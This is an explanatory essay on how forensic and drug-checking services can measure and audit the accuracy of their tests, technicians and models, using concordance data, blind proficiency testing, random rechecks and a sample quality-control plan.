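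Mandatory confirmation of colour tests protects an innocent person only if they can go home while they wait for the result. If they are in jail because they can't afford bail, a rule against early guilty pleas could keep them there longer. An officer who finds a suspicious crumb can send it to the laboratory and issue a summons if the result is positive. The main drawback is that some guilty people won't answer the summons, which matters less in a case about a crumb than in one about a kilogram.

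A mandatory rule also has to define what counts as confirmation. It should require evidence that could expose the machine's mistake, such as bank records for a face match or a different kind of test for a powder. If a second officer can confirm a match by glancing at the same two photographs, the rule adds another person but no new evidence.

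## How can an organisation tell whether its checks still work?

Confirming a result protects the person it concerns. If an organisation keeps and compares those confirmations, it can also learn how often its tools and staff are wrong. It has to choose carefully which results to check, because checking only the easy ones can hide the most important errors.

### What New York counted as agreement

While two of its drug-checking technicians were in training, New York City's health department sent every sample they tested to the Pennsylvania laboratory described earlier. It then compared the laboratory's list of drugs with the technician's, which was based on the infrared scan, test strips and the client's account. Estrada and colleagues report that both technicians finished above the 90% target for concordance, the share of samples on which the two lists agree under the department's rules.

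| | Technician A | Technician B |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | 151 | 211 |
| Concordant | 137 (90.7%) | 196 (92.9%) |
| 95% interval, calculated from the counts | 85–94% | 89–96% |
| Reported a drug that was not there | 5 | 7 |
| Missed a drug that was there | 9 | 8 |
| Length of training | 33 weeks | 38 weeks |

Any true rate within the interval could plausibly have produced the result. Both intervals include rates below 90%, so neither technician had clearly met the target.

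The department ended the evaluation after a technician reached 90%, which makes passing easier because each extra look at the running total gives a weak technician another chance to pass. Someone whose true rate is 85% has about a one in five chance of scoring at least 90% on 50 samples, and about one in 20 on 150. But the total includes mistakes from the first weeks, so a technician who improved may have been better by the end than their overall score.

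Concordance is also much more lenient than sensitivity. The department left out inactive substances, precursors, metabolites, related compounds and anything the laboratory found only in traces. A supervisor could also excuse a miss if the drug was close to infrared's 5% limit, absent from the library, hidden by another drug's signal or beyond what the trainee knew at that point.

In one sample, Technician A found procaine and fentanyl. The laboratory also found tramadol, another opioid, at an estimated 3.5 times the amount of fentanyl. The library had no entry for tramadol at the time, so the sample counted as concordant. That is fair to the technician, who can't match a spectrum to a missing entry, but the client's result still left out the most abundant drug in the sample.

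The mix of samples affects the score too. Stimulants in New York usually contain a few easily identified compounds, while opioids contain more. If a technician got 98% of stimulants and 80% of opioids right, and 60% of the samples were stimulants, the overall score would be 91%. The study doesn't give separate rates for stimulants and opioids. It also reports 29 samples with missed drugs such as heroin, but 29 is its total for all disagreements, and only 17 of those involved a miss.

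A service could use the lenient score for training and publish a stricter one beside it. The stricter score would count every active drug that the laboratory found but the client's result left out.

### The misses nobody looks for

Few services can afford to send every sample to a laboratory, but a service that sends only the samples that test positive can't tell how many it has missed. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 samples contain fluorofentanyl and a service uses the classifier built by Gozdzialski and colleagues. At its published error rates, the classifier would find 61 of the 100 and wrongly flag about 23 others. The laboratory would confirm 61 of the roughly 84 positives, so the service would learn that about 73% of its positive results were right, but it would not learn about the 39 samples it missed.

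It would learn nothing about the other 39 samples, which are among the 916 negatives that nobody sent, so its records would contain no misses. Police have a similar problem, because they investigate the candidates an examiner accepts and may never learn that the examiner rejected the right one.

The remedy is to send a random sample of the negatives as well. A sample of 100 would contain about four of the misses. Scaling up to all 916 negatives gives an estimate of 37 misses and a sensitivity of 62%, close to the true 61%. With only four misses in the sample, though, the sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 81%.

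If the laboratory finds no misses, the service still can't conclude that there are none. If a share *m* of negatives are wrong, the chance of finding no misses among *n* random negatives is (1 − *m*)^*n*. Setting this chance at 5% gives the largest miss rate that the result leaves plausible:

*m* ≈ 3 / *n*

If an organisation rechecks 300 negative results and finds no misses, the miss rate among its negatives could still be as high as about 1%. If it rechecks only 30, the rate could be as high as about 10%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of results checked.

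Even a 1% error rate among negative results can be poor if the drug is rare. Suppose carfentanil is in 1% of samples and the tool never detects it. Every result is then negative and only 1% of them are wrong, so rechecking 300 negatives and finding no errors would barely rule out such a tool. To measure sensitivity to a rare drug, a service needs samples known to contain it.

According to Schmidt and Estrada's *Setting Up a Drug-Checking Program*, technicians in New York send every tenth sample to the laboratory once they have finished training. They also send samples that they can't confidently identify or that have caused a bad reaction. These unusual samples are a good way to find new drugs, but they need separate records because technicians probably make errors on them more often, which would distort an estimate of the ordinary error rate.

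If every tenth sample is checked, a technician who knows that the next sample is the tenth may take more care with it. It would be better for a computer to choose samples at random after the technician has recorded a result.

### When the supply or the tool changes

A good track record can go out of date. If a new adulterant is missing from both the reference library and a model's training data, a library search may leave some peaks unexplained or match them to another substance. The model will choose among the drugs it was trained on unless novelty detection flags the sample.

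BTMPS, an industrial chemical used to protect plastics, shows how quickly this can happen. According to *Articles You Might Have Missed*, a digest of toxicology research, laboratories first detected it in American fentanyl samples in Portland and Philadelphia in June 2024. By September it had turned up in nearly every state, and 56% of fentanyl samples in Los Angeles contained it. Nobody knows how long it had been in the supply before laboratories detected it.

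Random checks can be too slow to catch such a change. Suppose a service sends two random samples a week to a laboratory that can recognise the new drug. If half of all samples contain the drug, the service has a 97% chance of finding it within five samples, or less than three weeks. If only a tenth contain it, the service needs 29 samples for a 95% chance, or about 15 weeks. New York's laboratory results take another three to six weeks to arrive. A small service therefore also needs alerts from other laboratories.

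Saved infrared scans can help a service measure the delay between a new drug's arrival and its addition to the library. Once the drug is in the library, the service can search its old scans for it and estimate when it arrived, provided the samples contained enough of it for infrared to detect.

Models can fall behind in the same way. Fluorofentanyl became common in British Columbia's opioids in 2022, according to *Novel adulterants in unregulated opioids and their associations with adverse events*. The neural network that detected fentanyl in 97% of the samples that were positive on test strips was trained on samples collected between 2018 and January 2021. New tests are needed to show whether that rate holds for the later supply.

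Clients' reactions can give an early warning. In the same study, reports of ill effects were about twice as common when an opioid sample contained a benzodiazepine, after adjustment for other factors. If several people report unusually long sedation and the scans show only fentanyl and caffeine, the service has good reason to suspect another substance. But the reports are rough evidence. The most commonly reported effect was fatal overdose, perhaps because some clients were describing a whole batch or checking drugs for someone else.

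The tools change too. Halifax and colleagues found that the 2021 lots of a common test strip were worse at detecting fentanyl and carfentanil than the 2017 lots, but better at detecting four other relatives of fentanyl. A service that tests each new lot only with fentanyl would miss some of these changes.

### Tests with known answers

*Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* compares proficiency tests to calibrating an instrument. Failing a test undermines any claim to accuracy, but passing one doesn't guarantee good results in the field. In a 1977 American study, laboratories made both kinds of error more often on hidden test samples than on declared ones.

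*Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes that study. Their laboratory, the Houston Forensic Science Center, has been hiding tests among its real cases since 2015. Staff separate from the analysts invent a suspect and an offence, prepare the evidence and send most of it through the police property room. An analyst who spots a test wins a coffee-shop gift card, and one who wrongly calls a real case a test pays a dollar.

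By the end of 2018, analysts had completed 901 of these test cases, all satisfactorily. They had recognised 51 as tests, sometimes because the handwriting on a form was too neat. One examiner correctly suspected that a gun was part of a test because it "smelled familiar", although she had never examined it.

The 901 cases cover very different kinds of work, so no single error rate applies to them all. For seized drugs, analysts completed 284 cases and recognised 31 as tests. By the rule of three, the other 253 are consistent with an error rate of up to about 1.2%. Most of the controlled drugs in these tests were common in Houston, so the results are little evidence of how well the laboratory would identify a drug it has never seen.

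The programme was still running in 2025, when the laboratory submitted 72 seized-drug tests, according to Houston Forensic Science Center's *Board of Directors Meeting* (2026). In 2018 the laboratory had aimed for 30 a month. Even if analysts got all 72 right, an error rate of 4% would still be plausible based on that year's tests alone.

*Latent Print Quality in Blind Proficiency Testing* (2025), a summary from CSAFE, a forensic statistics centre at Iowa State University, describes 376 fingerprints that Houston's quality staff put into 144 test cases over two years. Examiners made no false identifications. When the database search included the right person among its candidates, they missed that person only twice.

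But the search put the right person in its top ten only 41.7% of the time. As a result, examiners reported no match for 41% of the test prints, even though the person who left each one was in the database. They missed the match for 28% of the clearest prints and 52% of the poorest.

Houston's rules count a case as satisfactory if the examiner found no match because the right person was missing from the candidate list. New York made a similar allowance for tramadol. An examiner can't be blamed for a candidate the software never returned, but a burglary victim needs the whole process to find the burglar. An organisation should therefore score its examiners' work separately from the whole process.

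The absence of false identifications is also weaker evidence than it seems. In Dror and Wertheim's first experiment, examiners made what appeared to be a genuine false identification on about one list in 300. At that rate, 376 prints would produce only about one false identification, so finding none would be unsurprising.

Police could test face searches in the same way, by submitting poor-quality images of volunteers. Some of the volunteers should not be in the database, so that police can measure how often reviewers accept a look-alike when every candidate is wrong.

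### When the answer key is wrong

Laboratory results can also be wrong, which makes a tool look worse than it is. Suppose 100 of 1,000 samples contain a drug, and the laboratory finds it in 95 of them but wrongly reports it in nine others. A perfect tool would agree with only 95 of the laboratory's 104 positives, so its sensitivity would appear to be 91%.

If the tool and the laboratory make the same mistake, comparing their results overstates the tool's accuracy. The mass spectrometry that Gozdzialski and colleagues used to label their spectra can't distinguish the isomers of fluorofentanyl. They also note that both methods may miss a component if there is too little of it for infrared to detect and mass spectrometry can't distinguish it from another compound. A model trained on that sample learns to treat the component as absent, and a test against the same labels counts this error as correct.

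Prepared samples can have wrong labels too. Houston's quality staff once contaminated a cocaine test with methamphetamine, and the analyst correctly reported both drugs. In another test, staff resubmitted a cigarette that carried too little PCP to detect. A supervisor reanalysed the samples from both submissions to confirm the results.

A service is right to investigate when the technician and the laboratory disagree. But if it investigates only disagreements, every correction in the technician's favour raises the concordance, while mistakes they share stay hidden. It should therefore also retest a few of the agreements, preferably with a different method.

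### Recording who overruled whom

A service that uses a model needs to know whether its technicians improve on the model's answers. It can find out by recording the model's answer, the technician's own reading, the final result and, for a random sample of cases, the laboratory's result. Suppose 200 such cases, each with a yes-or-no answer, came out like this:

| | Model was right | Model was wrong |
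|---|---|---|
| Technician accepted its answer | 170 | 10 |
| Technician changed its answer | 8 | 12 |

The technicians raised accuracy from 89% to 91%. They corrected 12 of the model's 22 mistakes but changed eight of its 178 correct answers to wrong ones. If the service had sent only the 20 changed answers to the laboratory, it would never have learned about the ten mistakes that the technicians accepted. This would again be selective confirmation, because the laboratory would test only the cases where technicians doubted the model.

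No drug-checking service seems to have published a log like this. The closest example in Houston comes from firearms, where a second examiner sometimes repeats a comparison without seeing the first one's conclusion. Hundl and colleagues report that the two examiners initially disagreed in eight of 40 such cases and settled all eight by discussion. The laboratory should keep both original conclusions, because the agreed answer alone wouldn't show that one examiner had changed their mind. Agreement also doesn't prove that the final answer was right.

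### A plan for a small service

A service that tests about 1,000 samples a year could start with the following checks. The numbers are a compromise between cost and precision, not an established standard.

| Check | Number a year | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory tests of random samples | 100 | How often ordinary results are wrong |
| Laboratory tests of opioids linked to ill effects | About 16 | Dangerous drugs that the service missed |
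| Laboratory tests of samples that staff can't identify | All | New drugs and gaps in the library |
| Prepared samples with known contents | 24 | Misses of rare drugs |
| Control tests on each new lot of strips | 6 strips per lot | Changes in the strips |

The estimate of 16 assumes that opioids, clients who have already used the drug and reported ill effects are as common as in British Columbia. New technicians would still send every sample to the laboratory at first. The service should judge them after a number of samples fixed in advance, such as 150, instead of stopping when they reach the target.

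If the 100 random tests find no missed drugs, the service may still be missing a drug in up to 3% of its samples. Three years of such results would lower that limit to 1%, but only if the drugs, tools and staff had stayed much the same, which is unlikely in an opioid market.

The service therefore also needs a rule for acting quickly on bad results. For example, it could investigate whenever at least two of the 25 random samples in a quarter contain an active drug that it missed. If its true miss rate were 2%, this rule would raise a false alarm in about 9% of quarters. If the rate rose to 10%, the service would have about a 73% chance of noticing within a quarter. During an investigation, it should stop reporting the drug in question as "not detected" and tell clients that its test for that drug is in doubt.

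A partner laboratory or another service could prepare the 24 known samples, two a month, and have someone posing as an ordinary client bring them in. Some should contain dilute fentanyl or carfentanil, some should contain only common cutting agents, and a few should contain a drug missing from the library, for which the right answer is "unidentified". Houston spent only $165 on supplies for its seized-drug tests in 2018 because police gave it drugs they were about to destroy. But it estimates that a full programme needs at least two staff, so a small service would have to share the work.

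Staff could test two strips from each new lot on fentanyl at the manufacturer's stated cut-off, two on carfentanil at its stated limit, and two on a fentanyl-free diphenhydramine solution at the strength clients' samples would have. The fentanyl test would have exposed the weaker 2021 lots before anyone relied on them.

Some services can't pay for this many laboratory tests. At British Columbia's rate of one sample in 65, a service of this size would get only about 15 laboratory results a year. If those 15 came from random samples and showed no misses, a miss rate as high as 18% would still be plausible. Twenty such services could pool their 300 results, which would lower that limit to about 1% for the group if there were still no misses. They would have to use similar tools and score misses the same way. They would also need to check each site's results, since a good average could hide one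 service that missed far more than the others.
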